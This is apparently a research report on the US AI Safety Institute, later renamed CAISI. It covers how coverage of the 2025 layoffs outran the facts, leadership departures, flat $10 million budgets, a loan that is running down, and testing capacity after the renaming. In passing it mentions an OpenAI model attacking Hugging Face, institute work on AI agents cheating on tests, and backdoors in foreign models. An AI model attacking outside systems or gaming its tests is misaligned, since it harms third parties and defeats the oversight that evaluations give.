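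### How the forecast became a fact

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was among the first to react, responding on the same day as the Axios story and before anyone had lost a job. Its statement, *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), was properly conditional, referring to cuts "if confirmed" and a "potential gutting". Its main argument was also sound. Most of NIST's experts on catastrophic AI risks had only recently left the private sector, so a rule aimed at new employees would remove the people the government had just recruited.

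Coverage dropped these conditions over the next two days. On 20 February Meyer wrote in Fortune that the institute was "effectively done for", though he added that the cuts "may" prove fatal. The head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another advocacy group, told him that "eliminating" the institute would do nothing for American companies' competitiveness, but neither original story had said that the administration planned to eliminate it. *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), from Axios, which had broken the story, described the administration as "targeting" the institute, but the rule applied to probationary workers across the government, not to the institute in particular.

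In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2025) called the firings "reported" and "planned" in places, but also wrote that Trump had "announced plans to dismiss 497 probationary employees". The figure came from unnamed sources, and Bloomberg had reported that its scope was undecided. By the end of the article, he wrote that the administration was "firing hundreds of AI experts" and compared the loss of "500 AI experts" with the 205 people who had earned AI doctorates in 2022.

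That comparison would have been wrong even if NIST had fired all 497 people on the list. Axios had reported that the list included 57% of the CHIPS subsidy staff. If the office had about 140 employees, as Reuters later reported, that was about 80 people who worked on semiconductor grants. The list also included CHIPS research staff and the 74 postdocs, who could have worked anywhere in NIST, which mostly does physical science. Nobody had published how many AI experts were on the list.

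Other accounts were even less accurate. TweakTown's *CHIPS Act expected to be killed after mass firings of NIST employees* changed the 500 to "thousands", which would have been most of the agency. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, kept the attribution to Axios but changed a possibility into a prediction. Only a few writers kept the original uncertainty. Nover, for example, thought the institute could be especially vulnerable, in *Trump plans firings at NIST, tasked with overseeing AI*.

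These articles mostly repeated two stories from one afternoon, but a reader who saw several of them might reasonably have thought that several reporters had confirmed the institute's destruction. The correction was also easy to miss. Axios reported in a newsletter for policy professionals, under a headline about Musk, that the institute had been spared, and the separate item on the 73 firings did not name the institute.

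Six weeks after the firings, hundreds of people were leaving NIST, most of them through voluntary programs. If Axios was right, the one round of dismissals had included no technical staff. Yet *Cutting NIST's Workforce Threatens American Tech Innovation and Leadership* (2025), a brief published at that time by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said Washington "is terminating" many of the researchers and engineers behind American progress in AI and other technologies. The brief's concern about the departures was still justified.

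The people who raised the alarm in February may still have been right. Some NIST employees had already received verbal notices, so the plan was probably real. The Center for AI Policy had asked the administration to exempt the agency's AI experts, which is roughly what happened. If Axios was right that opposition in Congress helped save the institute, the stark reporting of the plan may be part of the reason NIST never carried it out in full.

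## Which senior and technical staff left, and which stayed?

Paul Christiano, who ran the institute's tests, stayed throughout 2025, but by June 2026 he had moved from leading the technical work to advising on it. Of the other five people on Kelly's leadership team, two had left by March 2025, two more had probably left by the end of June, and the fifth is hard to trace. There is no sign that NIST dismissed any of them.

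### The 2024 leadership team

Rob Reich, the senior adviser, was the first to leave. His last day was 17 January 2025, the Friday before Trump's inauguration. Stanford University had lent him to the government for nine months, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Rob Reich and Gabriel Weintraub Take Leave from Stanford to Advise Governments*, and he served almost exactly that long. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk he gave to an AI safety nonprofit that March, Reich (2025) said he had seriously considered staying, but he was using up his sabbatical and didn't know what would become of the institute. So the change of administration had some influence on his decision, although he was due to leave around then anyway.

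Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, left to direct the AI and emerging technology program at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Brookings (2025) announced the appointment on 30 January, ten days after the inauguration, and gave her start date as 10 March. Such a job usually takes more than ten days to fill, so she had probably decided to leave, or at least begun talking to Brookings, while Biden was still president.

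Tabassi may have left the institute before she left NIST. The announcement described her as NIST's chief AI adviser and did not mention the institute, and Brookings' later biography, *Elham Tabassi*, also lists adviser as her most recent job. In his March talk, Reich called Christiano the institute's chief technology officer, which would be consistent with Christiano having already taken over her role. But Reich was speaking off the cuff and also got the date of the inauguration wrong, so this is weak evidence. Either way, NIST lost someone with more than 25 years in the civil service, who was the lead author of its AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide for organizations that build or use AI.

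Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was also on loan, from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI). His ISI profile, *Adam Russell*, describes his time at the AI institute as an assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and other outside bodies lend people to federal agencies. He is now on a similar loan to the National Science Foundation. The profile doesn't give a date for his return from the AI institute.

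Russell and Mara Campbell, who ran operations, had probably both left by late June 2025, judging by NIST's online staff directory, which is the best available clue about Campbell. The directory puts a label in brackets after each name, such as "Fed" for a federal employee. The brackets are empty on NIST's *Adam Russell* (2024), NIST's *Mara Quintero Campbell* (2024) and NIST's *Robert Reich* (2024), all last updated on 27 June 2025. Reich had been gone for five months by then, so the empty brackets probably mean that the person has left, and the date is probably when somebody tidied up the records.

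Campbell's reasons for leaving and her next job are unknown. She came from the Economic Development Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, so she may have returned there or moved elsewhere in the department. By March 2026, Andrew Kane held her old title of chief of staff.

Mark Latonero, the head of international engagement, is the hardest to trace. In November 2025 his page, NIST's *Mark Latonero* (2022), still had the "Fed" label and his 2024 title. If NIST did clear the labels of people who had left in June, he was probably still a NIST employee then. But NIST had not updated the page since April 2024, and he had worked elsewhere in the agency before the institute existed, so he could have moved to another NIST office.

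### Christiano's changing role

Christiano's departure would have hurt the institute's testing most, but accounts of his position conflict. In July 2026 *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, still called him the institute's head of AI safety. But that month he described himself on his website as a technical adviser who had "previously" been the technical lead, under both names the institute had used by then. He was also executive director of the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit he had founded before joining the government.

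His own account is more likely to be right, and other sources support it. Alignment Research Center staff listings name him as executive director. MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a profile from a program that trains AI safety researchers, already gave his title at the institute as technical adviser in June 2026. An outdated NIST page would explain the error. NIST's *Paul Christiano* (2024) still listed him as head of AI safety in January 2026, and NIST had not updated the page since the month he was appointed.

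He was technical lead after the renaming in June 2025 and had become an adviser by June 2026. A two-year appointment starting in April 2024 would have ended in April 2026, but the length of his appointment isn't public. He probably returned to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, between June and July, since the June profile doesn't mention a current job there and the July website does. He now works for the institute one day a week as a special government employee, a category for outside experts who serve part-time.

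In September 2026 Christiano also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation's announcement says he remains an adviser to the institute and will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he "served" as an adviser, which suggests he had left.

The second recusal matters more for the institute because it keeps Christiano out of its tests, even of models from companies he has no ties to. The rule makes sense, since a harsh result for a competitor could benefit OpenAI. He can presumably still advise on guidelines and testing methods, but the institute has lost most of the work it hired him to do. This happened in 2026, so it is not one of the 2025 losses.

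| Person and 2024 role | What happened | Type of departure |
|---|---|---|
| Rob Reich, senior adviser | Left 17 January 2025; returned to Stanford | End of a loan, which he chose not to extend |
| Elham Tabassi, chief technology officer | Started at Brookings on 10 March 2025 | Voluntary |
| Adam Russell, chief vision officer | Returned to his university, probably by June 2025 | End of a loan |
| Mara Campbell, acting chief operating officer | Probably gone by June 2025; next job unknown | Unknown |
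| Mark Latonero, head of international engagement | Possibly still at NIST in November 2025 | None known |
| Paul Christiano, head of AI safety | Technical lead into the second half of 2025 or later; part-time adviser in 2026 | Reduced role, apparently voluntary |

### Evaluators and policy staff

Much less is public about the people who ran the tests. The 2024 technical report on o1 lists the two institutes as its authors, not individuals. The best evidence about the rest of the staff is still Reich's talk on 12 March 2025, nine days after NIST dismissed its 73 probationary employees. He said that the "vast majority" of people who had joined under Biden still worked there. He believed that a few others besides Kelly had left, all by choice. He had worried that the cuts would "unintentionally disembowel" the institute, but as far as he knew this had not happened.

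Reich had left the institute two months earlier and said he was speaking to the best of his knowledge. But he had worked with these people for nine months, and his account matches reports that the firings had spared the institute. He was also openly worried about losses, so he had little reason to play them down.

Even a few departures could be a large share of an office this small. Reich recalled 20 to 25 people at a staff retreat in the summer of 2024. If three people left in addition to Kelly and Reich, the five departures would be a fifth of a team of 25, though it would still be fair to say that the vast majority remained. The team kept growing after the summer, so the real share was probably lower.

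Conrad Stosz came to the institute from the White House budget office on a temporary assignment in April 2024 and then became its full-time head of policy, according to CDO Magazine. Reich mentioned a researcher, Tony Wang, who joined around the middle of summer 2024. Neither account covers what the two men did in 2025.

Any list of departures built this way will be incomplete and skewed. Press releases often cover senior people's job changes but seldom engineers'. People who move to a university or think tank usually have a public biography, but those who join a company's security team may not. Biographies also rarely explain why a person left, so dismissals are the easiest kind of exit to miss. Nobody on the list was fired, but that doesn't rule out NIST having dismissed a few junior people or let their appointments lapse.

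### How the institute hires

The institute's first team held several kinds of appointment, many of them temporary. Reich said it had to make do with "couch change" from the Commerce Department. He joked that one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford was paying him. Staff loans like his and Russell's let a new office get senior people quickly and cheaply, but their employers expect them back.

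Stosz's assignment from another federal agency worked in a similar way, except that he then took a job at the institute that sounds permanent. NIST can also hire people on term appointments, or use a special, temporary authority to recruit experts in critical technologies. In February 2026 Senator Todd Young introduced a bill that would extend that authority through 2035, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial site that tracks legislation. The bill would also set research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside the government.

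An office that relies on fixed-term and loaned staff can shrink without layoffs if it doesn't replace people when their time there ends, and the federal hiring freeze made that more likely in 2025.

Lower pay than in industry makes departing staff harder to replace. At the 2024 retreat, a colleague thanked the staff for joining the institute when they could have earned much more in industry. Reich objected to the premise. He told them they were working on the century's most consequential technology for the most powerful country in the world, and asked why they would prefer a startup. His argument may well persuade some people, but it works best on those who can afford the pay cut and trust that the job will still exist in a year, which was hard to trust in 2025.

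The institute's small size adds to the problem. If all seven of the 2024 leaders were at the retreat, only 13 to 18 other attendees were available to build and run tests, write guidance and handle administration. The institute covers hacking, biology and chemistry as well as the general behavior of AI models, and a cybersecurity specialist can't easily take over the biology tests. With so few staff, some subjects probably depended on one or two people.

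Departing evaluators can leave behind code and documentation, but much of their skill is unwritten judgment, such as telling a model's failures from faults in the testing software, as the staff did with o1. An equally qualified newcomer could easily miss those faults at first. Replacing someone also takes time, because the institute has to find a candidate who knows current AI systems and will accept federal pay, and anyone working with intelligence agencies probably needs a security clearance as well.

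### Recruitment since the losses

NIST was looking for technical staff by the end of 2025. It published the institute's open invitation to AI experts on 19 December, and the invitation was still being covered in March 2026. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) lists the people it wanted: software engineers, AI research engineers and scientists, cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists, computational and structural biologists, and researchers who study how to measure AI systems. The jobs were in San Francisco and Washington.

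The list covers nearly every skill that the institute's tests require. The institute may have been short of people in all of these fields, but it could equally have been growing. The administration's AI Action Plan had given it seventeen tasks, and Smith describes the invitation as part of scaling up to carry them out. The institute may have been open to guest researchers and partnerships with nonprofits because these didn't require new federal positions during the freeze.

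Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, testified to the House science committee in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector, especially the experts needed for testing. He wanted an organization that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", and said this would take resources.

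Kratsios was answering a question from Representative Jay Obernolte, who was sponsoring a bill to write the institute into law and wanted more money for it, so the conversation was bound to turn to what the institute lacked. Kratsios gave no figures for vacancies or rejected offers. Still, as a senior Trump official, he had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it was to staff an office that the administration had run for a year and a half.

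Tours of duty can attract engineers who would never make a career in government but might agree to two years of it. They would arrive knowing how the leading companies currently build and test their models, knowledge that goes out of date quickly. But short stays require constant hiring. A team of 24 in which everyone stays for two years has to recruit 12 people a year, and at any moment its members have been there for an average of one year. If each newcomer needs three months to become fully useful, the team loses three person-years of work annually, an eighth of its total. Four-year stays would halve both the hiring and the lost work, and double the average time members have been on the team.

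Few technical hires from 2025 and 2026 are publicly known by name. The most prominent was Collin Burns, and the abrupt end of his appointment as director in April 2026 may have discouraged other researchers at Anthropic, and perhaps at other companies, from joining. Transformer argues that a law establishing the institute would make it more stable and so help it attract talent. This seems right, although a law wouldn't have protected Burns.

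### Did the core team survive?

Most of the evidence suggests that the institute kept its core technical staff in 2025. According to Reich, most of the staff remained after the March firings, and Axios reported that no technical employees were among those fired. Christiano was still technical lead after the renaming. The senior people known to have left did non-technical work, except possibly Tabassi.

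Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the institute was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But its only example was Christiano, whom it wrongly described as still in charge of AI safety. He had by then cut back to advising. The institute's reputation may therefore have been partly out of date, and it is hard to tell how much of it depended on other people.

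A stable headcount could still hide a loss of experience. If an office replaces a researcher who has two years of practice with a recent graduate, its headcount stays the same, but it can do less for a while. Something like this probably happened among the institute's leaders. At least three of the seven from 2024 had left by March 2025, and most likely five by the end of June. They took with them contacts in foreign governments, universities and the rest of NIST that the institute had spent a year building.

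However, there is little direct evidence of such a loss among the evaluators in 2025, and the risk may have been greater a year later. Much of the staff arrived in the summer of 2024. Anyone who came on a two-year appointment would have reached the end of it in the summer of 2026, at about the time Christiano stepped back and Kratsios was describing how hard it was to recruit. The number of staff with such appointments is unknown. A list of the technical staff's start dates, without names, would be enough to show whether the people who tested o1 are still there.

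## Was the institute's budget cut?

Congress did not cut the institute's budget. The institute received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. The deep cut reported in 2025 was proposed for NIST as a whole, and Congress rejected it. But $10 million buys a little less each year, and the institute has been supplementing it with a loan that will run out.

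### Requests, appropriations and authorizations

A budget request is only the first step toward spending, and *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) lists the rest. Subcommittees in the House and the Senate each write a version of the spending bill, the two chambers settle their differences, and the president signs the result. NIST then drafts a spending plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it before the money arrives.

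The institute has received an appropriation every year since 2024, though it has never had an authorization, which only sets a ceiling on funding. A bill now in the House would authorize $20 million a year for it but would not provide the money. The president's 2026 request would have cut NIST by more than a quarter, but NIST's funding never fell to that level.

Congress set a maximum but no minimum for the institute's share of the 2026 appropriation. According to Federal Budget IQ, which follows spending bills, the explanatory statement that lawmakers published with the act directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, of which "up to" $10 million is for the institute. The department could therefore have given the institute less than $10 million without defying Congress. It apparently didn't, because NIST's later documents put the institute's base budget at $11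 million.

### The cut that Congress rejected

In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), NIST requested $831.9 million, about $628 million less than Congress had provided for 2024. Nearly half of that drop had already happened by 2025. The 2024 budget included $303 million in earmarks, which are projects that members of Congress choose for outside organizations, and the 2025 budget had none. The request was a cut of $325 million from 2025, the figure that MeriTalk used.

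About $175 million of the $325 million would have come from ending the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a program that helps small manufacturers. The other $150 million would have come from NIST's science account, mostly from its laboratories.

A House subcommittee responded by proposing an increase of nearly $123 million. In January 2026 the two chambers agreed on a final bill that mostly ignored the administration's requests, as FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported. NIST received $1.85 billion, more than twice the president's request.

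That total exaggerates how well NIST did. Federal Budget IQ reported an increase of $392 million in the science account, but the account also contained $405 million in new earmarks. Gates and Szakal (2026) separate the two in *NIST Budget Update* and show that laboratory funding fell 1.6%, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, far less than the 17% cut the administration had proposed.

| Fiscal year | Requested for NIST | Provided for NIST | Provided for NIST, without earmarks | Requested for the institute | Provided for the institute |
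|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | — | $1,460 million | $1,157 million | None; the institute did not exist yet | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | — | $1,157 million | $1,157 million | — | $10 million |
| 2026 | $832 million | $1,847 million | $1,184 million | No separate sum in NIST's summary | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $854 million | Not settled by mid-November 2026 | Not settled | $27 million | Not settled |

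The dashes mark requests by the Biden administration, which came before the losses of 2025. In the 2024 row, the figure in the fourth column is NIST's total minus earmarks. It matches the 2025 figure, so NIST's own programs had the same budget in both years.

The institute was not on NIST's list of programs to cut in the 2026 budget request. NIST said the laboratory cuts were partly meant to let it keep investing in AI and quantum science. The subjects it planned to reduce or drop included environmental metrology, atomic spectroscopy and health science. The White House gave a different reason for cutting NIST, saying the agency had funded curricula promoting a "radical climate agenda".

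The institute could still have lost money, because it draws on the same science account. If the administration had cut the institute's budget at the laboratories' average rate, it would have lost about $1.7 million.

NIST lost many of the people anyway. According to the 2026 submission, the science account paid for 2,650 full-time equivalents in 2024, and the request would have cut that to 2,007. (A full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year.) NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the actual figure for 2025 as 2,218. About two-thirds of the proposed staff reduction had therefore taken place by the end of September 2025, more than three months before Congress agreed to keep the money. The 2024 figure may describe planned staffing, in which case the true drop was somewhat different. The buyouts and other departures of 2025 did not need Congress's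 approval, so rejecting the budget request could not prevent them.

### What $10 million buys

Inflation reduces the buying power of flat funding, though not by much in two years. In its 2027 submission, NIST added 1.7%, or $947,000, to its $56 million AI budget to cover rising costs. If the institute's costs rose at that rate from 2024 to 2026, its $10 million in 2026 bought what $9.7 million would have bought in 2024. NIST's rate is probably low, since it includes no federal pay raise for 2027. At 3% a year, the institute would have lost about $570,000 in buying power.

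Those losses equal the cost of one or two employees. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. It adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. On these assumptions, $10 million supports about 22 people, roughly the size of the team Reich remembered from the summer of 2024. The appropriation has been enough to keep a team of that size but not to expand it.

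The institute might be able to afford a few more people than that. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for everyone, but in its 2027 submission NIST planned to pay most of the institute's new specialists either $143,913 or $169,279.

The institute's added duties stretched its budget far more than two years of inflation could. The AI Action Plan listed seventeen tasks for it in July 2025, and Congress's next appropriation was no larger than the one before. If the institute divided $10 million evenly, each task would get less than $600,000, enough to pay for fewer than two people on IFP's figures. The tasks vary in size, though, and some overlap with work the institute was already doing. The plan is also, as IFP notes, a set of recommendations, so the institute can legally leave some of it undone.

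### The loan

The institute also has money from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for better technology. According to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), the fund provided $10 million in July 2024 to support the institute's growth. The money was for building evaluation tools, testing models and safeguards, issuing guidance and doing technical research. It was meant to give federal agencies one place to get help checking AI systems before using them, a narrower purpose than the institute's national security work.

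At least part of the money is a loan, although Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, described it at the time as a "one-time grant". The Technology Modernization Fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, lists repayment as 20% complete, which probably means that NIST has paid back $2 million.

Some accounts give the institute's 2026 funding as about $15 million because they include part of the $10 million loan. IFP and Transformer spread the loan evenly over 2025 and 2026 and add half of it to the 2026 appropriation.

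The even split is a simplification, since NIST's budget documents show that the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses the fund, transferred $5.7 million in 2024 and $4.3 million in 2025. The transfers total exactly $10 million, so they are almost certainly the loan. NIST had not spent any of the first transfer by the end of fiscal year 2024. By about April 2026 it had committed $6.2 million, leaving $3.8 million. The $15 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the institute had available in 2026, but nobody has published what it spent.

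The end of the loan could have a much larger effect than inflation. If Congress provides $10 million again for 2027 and the loan is used up, the institute's funding will fall by a third, from about $15 million to $10 million, with no change in its appropriation. The drop may be more gradual, because at the rate NIST had been spending the loan, about $300,000 a month, the remaining money would last until roughly the middle of 2027.

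The drop could get worse if NIST has to repay the other $8 million from the institute's own appropriation, since that would use up most of a year's funding. In June 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, offered and then withdrew an amendment on reimbursing loans.

### The 2027 request and the spending bills

In its 2027 request, the administration proposed increasing the institute's budget by $16 million, from a base of $11 million to $27 million, and adding 34 positions. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST expected to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without it.

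In June 2026, Gates and Szakal, who work on NIST's budget and planning, put the total at $28 million. They seem to have counted the $947,000 inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work as the institute's. The $11 million base is $1 million above Congress's maximum for the institute, and NIST's $56 million AI budget is $1 million above Congress's minimum for AI. NIST may have added the same $1 million to both.

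The same request would have cut NIST's budget by $993 million, two-thirds of it earmarks. FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027* described the request as another attempt to "gut" the agency's work. That is fair for much of the agency but not for the institute, which had become one of the few parts of NIST that the administration wanted to enlarge. NIST proposed cutting its quantum program by 32% and its biotechnology program by 35%, and increasing its AI budget.

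Congress has been more receptive to the laboratory cuts this time. The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 spending bill by 32 votes to 28 in May, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president asked for and 14% less than they got for 2026. The committee kept the manufacturing program and added $275 million in earmarks, so NIST's total of $1.3 billion doesn't show how much the laboratories would lose.

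NIST's comparison of the House bill with the request doesn't give a separate figure for the institute. The House committee may have funded some or all of the increase, but only by taking the money from other laboratory work. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its own bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

### H.R. 9363 and the $100 million amendment

The main proposal to authorize the institute is H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Obernolte, a California Republican. It would establish the institute in law under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. That is twice the current appropriation, a third more than the $15 million the institute had with the loan, and $7 million less than the administration requested for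 2027. Appropriators could still provide less, or nothing.

The bill would also end the office's legal basis five years after enactment. If Congress passed it in late 2026, that legal basis would expire in late 2031, a few months into the last year for which the bill authorizes money.

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. The committee says members added work on standards for AI agents, on ways to explain and interpret AI systems, and on trends in AI that does its own research. They added no money for this work.

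Obernolte himself thought $20 million was "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Lofgren said she would have supported the larger sum, so the amendment had backing from both parties. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts.

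Transformer attributes the retreat to a procedural rule. Its two unnamed sources said that House bills can't authorize spending above a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and that the ceiling is currently $20 million. This fits the remarks of Brian Babin, the science committee's Republican chairman, who said at the meeting that he supported a higher figure but did not want the funding level to "undermine future progress on the bill".

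Transformer also reports that the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. But the committee's record shows that Obernolte offered the $100 million amendment and then withdrew it, and Roll Call reports the same. The committee's record is more reliable on this point. Transformer could still be right about the ceiling, since a member can offer an amendment to make a point and then withdraw it because it would break the rules.

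The earlier *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would also authorize $100 million for the institute, according to Transformer. Obernolte wrote this discussion draft with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, and they had not introduced it as of July. Its provision overriding state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats, which all but ended its chances in this Congress. H.R. 9363 has better prospects, but there is no sign that the full House has voted on it.

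### How much does the institute need?

IFP made the most detailed estimate. It listed the institute's tasks, worked out how many people each would take, and added the costs of contracts, computing and support staff. A "limited" institute, which would run basic evaluations of new models and create basic standards, would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" one that could carry out every task would cost $84 million. The largest part of the $84 million is the $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Running the evaluations and monitoring AI progress would cost another $13.7 million.

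The administration's $27 million request is close to the first figure. But IFP argues that the request was already out of date when IFP published its estimate, because the administration prepared it before Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, models that were much better at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

IFP based the staffing levels in its estimate partly on conversations with people at AI evaluation organizations, who may be inclined to think that testing needs more staff. IFP also advocates for a larger institute. The estimate is still useful because IFP published its assumptions, so a skeptic can remove a team or lower a salary and recalculate the total. Obernolte's "closer to $100 million" has no such breakdown.

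Kratsios's testimony in July showed that the case for growth has support inside the administration. At the same hearing, Obernolte pointed to that week's news that an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stevens argued more simply in 2024 that one-time money was no substitute for "consistent and sufficient appropriations". Her argument has grown stronger as the loan runs down, because an office can't easily offer someone a permanent job with money that will be gone in a year.

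There are also good reasons for restraint in funding the institute. Obernolte acknowledged that nobody can yet know how much it needs to do its job. IFP's own analysis also gives some reasons to start small. Evaluations can last for years once staff have built them, so the largest teams may be needed only at the start. Other agencies can help build tests that require nuclear, biological or chemical expertise, and companies already do much of the general testing of what models can do. Transformer also points out that more money would not oblige anyone to act on the institute's findings.

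NIST has been slow to spend its AI money, which is the strongest evidence for caution about a much larger budget. In fiscal year 2025 it committed $38.2 million of the $51 million it received for AI, or about 75%, while its quantum and biotechnology programs each committed about 97% of theirs. NIST did not lose the remaining AI money, because it planned to commit $70 million in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation. But if it can't spend its current AI budget on time, it may struggle to use five or ten times as much.

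These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so the institute may not have caused the shortfall. The hiring freeze, the institute's lack of a director and delays in approving contracts could all have slowed spending, and a larger appropriation would not have fixed any of them. The institute may also have been spending the loan first, in which case the unspent appropriation could soften the drop in funding when the loan ends.

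The administration could fund at least a modest expansion in other ways. IFP suggests moving funds within NIST's science account or using a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses. The $16 million increase that NIST requested is less than 2% of its 2026 laboratory budget. Officials may be reluctant to move that much because far exceeding Congress's figure of "up to $10 million" could look like ignoring the appropriators. Moving it would also take money from laboratories that lost hundreds of staff in 2025 and may lose more than a tenth of their funding in 2027.

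## How much evaluation capacity remained after the June 2025 renaming?

The institute kept most of its capacity to test AI models after the renaming, and by mid-2026 it had access to more companies' models than before. Its budget stayed flat and its staff probably did too, but the administration gave it many more tasks. It had little say in the government's biggest decisions about the models it was testing.

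### What the renaming changed

On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the administration planned to adopt that name within days. One of its two unnamed sources had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the institute kept largely the same responsibilities. On 3 June, Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He didn't explain in the announcement why "safety" had been dropped from the planned name.

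In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick explained the renaming by saying that people had used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is an odd description of the institute, which had never regulated anyone. He also gave the more practical reason that the department would use its scientific expertise to evaluate fast-developing AI systems and find threats in them, which the institute was already doing.

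Most of the six tasks in the statement continue earlier work. The institute would still write voluntary guidelines, make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and work with other agencies. The new tasks mainly concern other countries. The institute would assess adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors (hidden means of control) in their models, and follow the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It would also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", whereas under Kelly its foreign work was mostly testing models with other countries' institutes.

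The statement doesn't formally end any existing task, but some of its wording is narrow. The institute should focus on "demonstrable risks", and the examples do not include loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. OpenAI's model posed this kind of risk a year later when it attacked Hugging Face. The statement mentions covert and malicious behavior only in adversaries' systems. Staff have still done some work on loss of control, studying how AI agents cheat on tests. The statement also doesn't mention civil society groups, which Rob Reich had dealt with in 2024.

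Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion article that the new name marked a shift from long-term risks and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The task list mostly supports Carson on testing. Carvao has a better case on the institute's purpose, because the institute now argues against foreign regulation as well as measuring AI systems.

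The second renaming changed even less. The institute was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by 12 October 2026, and NIST's current page for it lists the same six tasks with "SI" in place of "AI". "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

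### Staff, money and computing

The institute doesn't seem to have published a headcount for any date after the layoffs, but NIST's budget documents allow a rough estimate. NIST's 2027 submission lists 93 positions across all of the agency's AI work in 2026. If the institute's share of those positions matches its share of the money ($11 million of $56 million), it has about 18. NIST's requested increase for 2027 comes to about $472,000 per position, and at that rate $11 million would pay for about 23 positions.

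Under IFP's cost assumptions, the appropriation alone would fund about 22 people. If the institute also spent $5 million of its loan during the year, on the same mix of staff, contracts and computing, the total would be 33. The institute was probably about the same size in 2026 as at the 2024 retreat (20 to 25 people) or somewhat larger. None of these estimates includes guest researchers or people lent by universities and other agencies.

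By January 2026 NIST was advertising a job for an AI research scientist at the institute, so it must have had an exemption from the federal hiring freeze for at least that job. The notice required US citizenship, which rules out many AI researchers, and the advertisement doesn't prove that anyone took the job. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that the institute had "experienced departures", without saying how many.

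The renaming didn't change the appropriation, which members of the House still put at $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (April 2026).

Little is known about the institute's computing resources. Under IFP's assumptions, computing would take about $700,000 a year out of a $10 million budget, but that is an estimate of what testing should cost, not the institute's actual spending. When a company gives the institute access to an unreleased model, the model usually runs on the company's computers. To examine a downloadable Chinese model, the institute has to run it on its own machines or rent some. The renaming put more emphasis on foreign models, so the institute may need more computing than it did in 2024, even if it has the same amount.

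### Access to models

Both of the original testing agreements continued after the renaming. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that the institute had recently worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute to find security problems in the two companies' systems. The companies then described the improvements they had made as a result. This is better evidence of remaining capacity than the agreements, because it means that six months after the layoffs, specialists were still finding faults that the companies thought worth fixing.

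A NIST slide from March 2026 appears to refer to three memoranda with leading developers. The third was probably xAI's unannounced agreement from the Biden administration.

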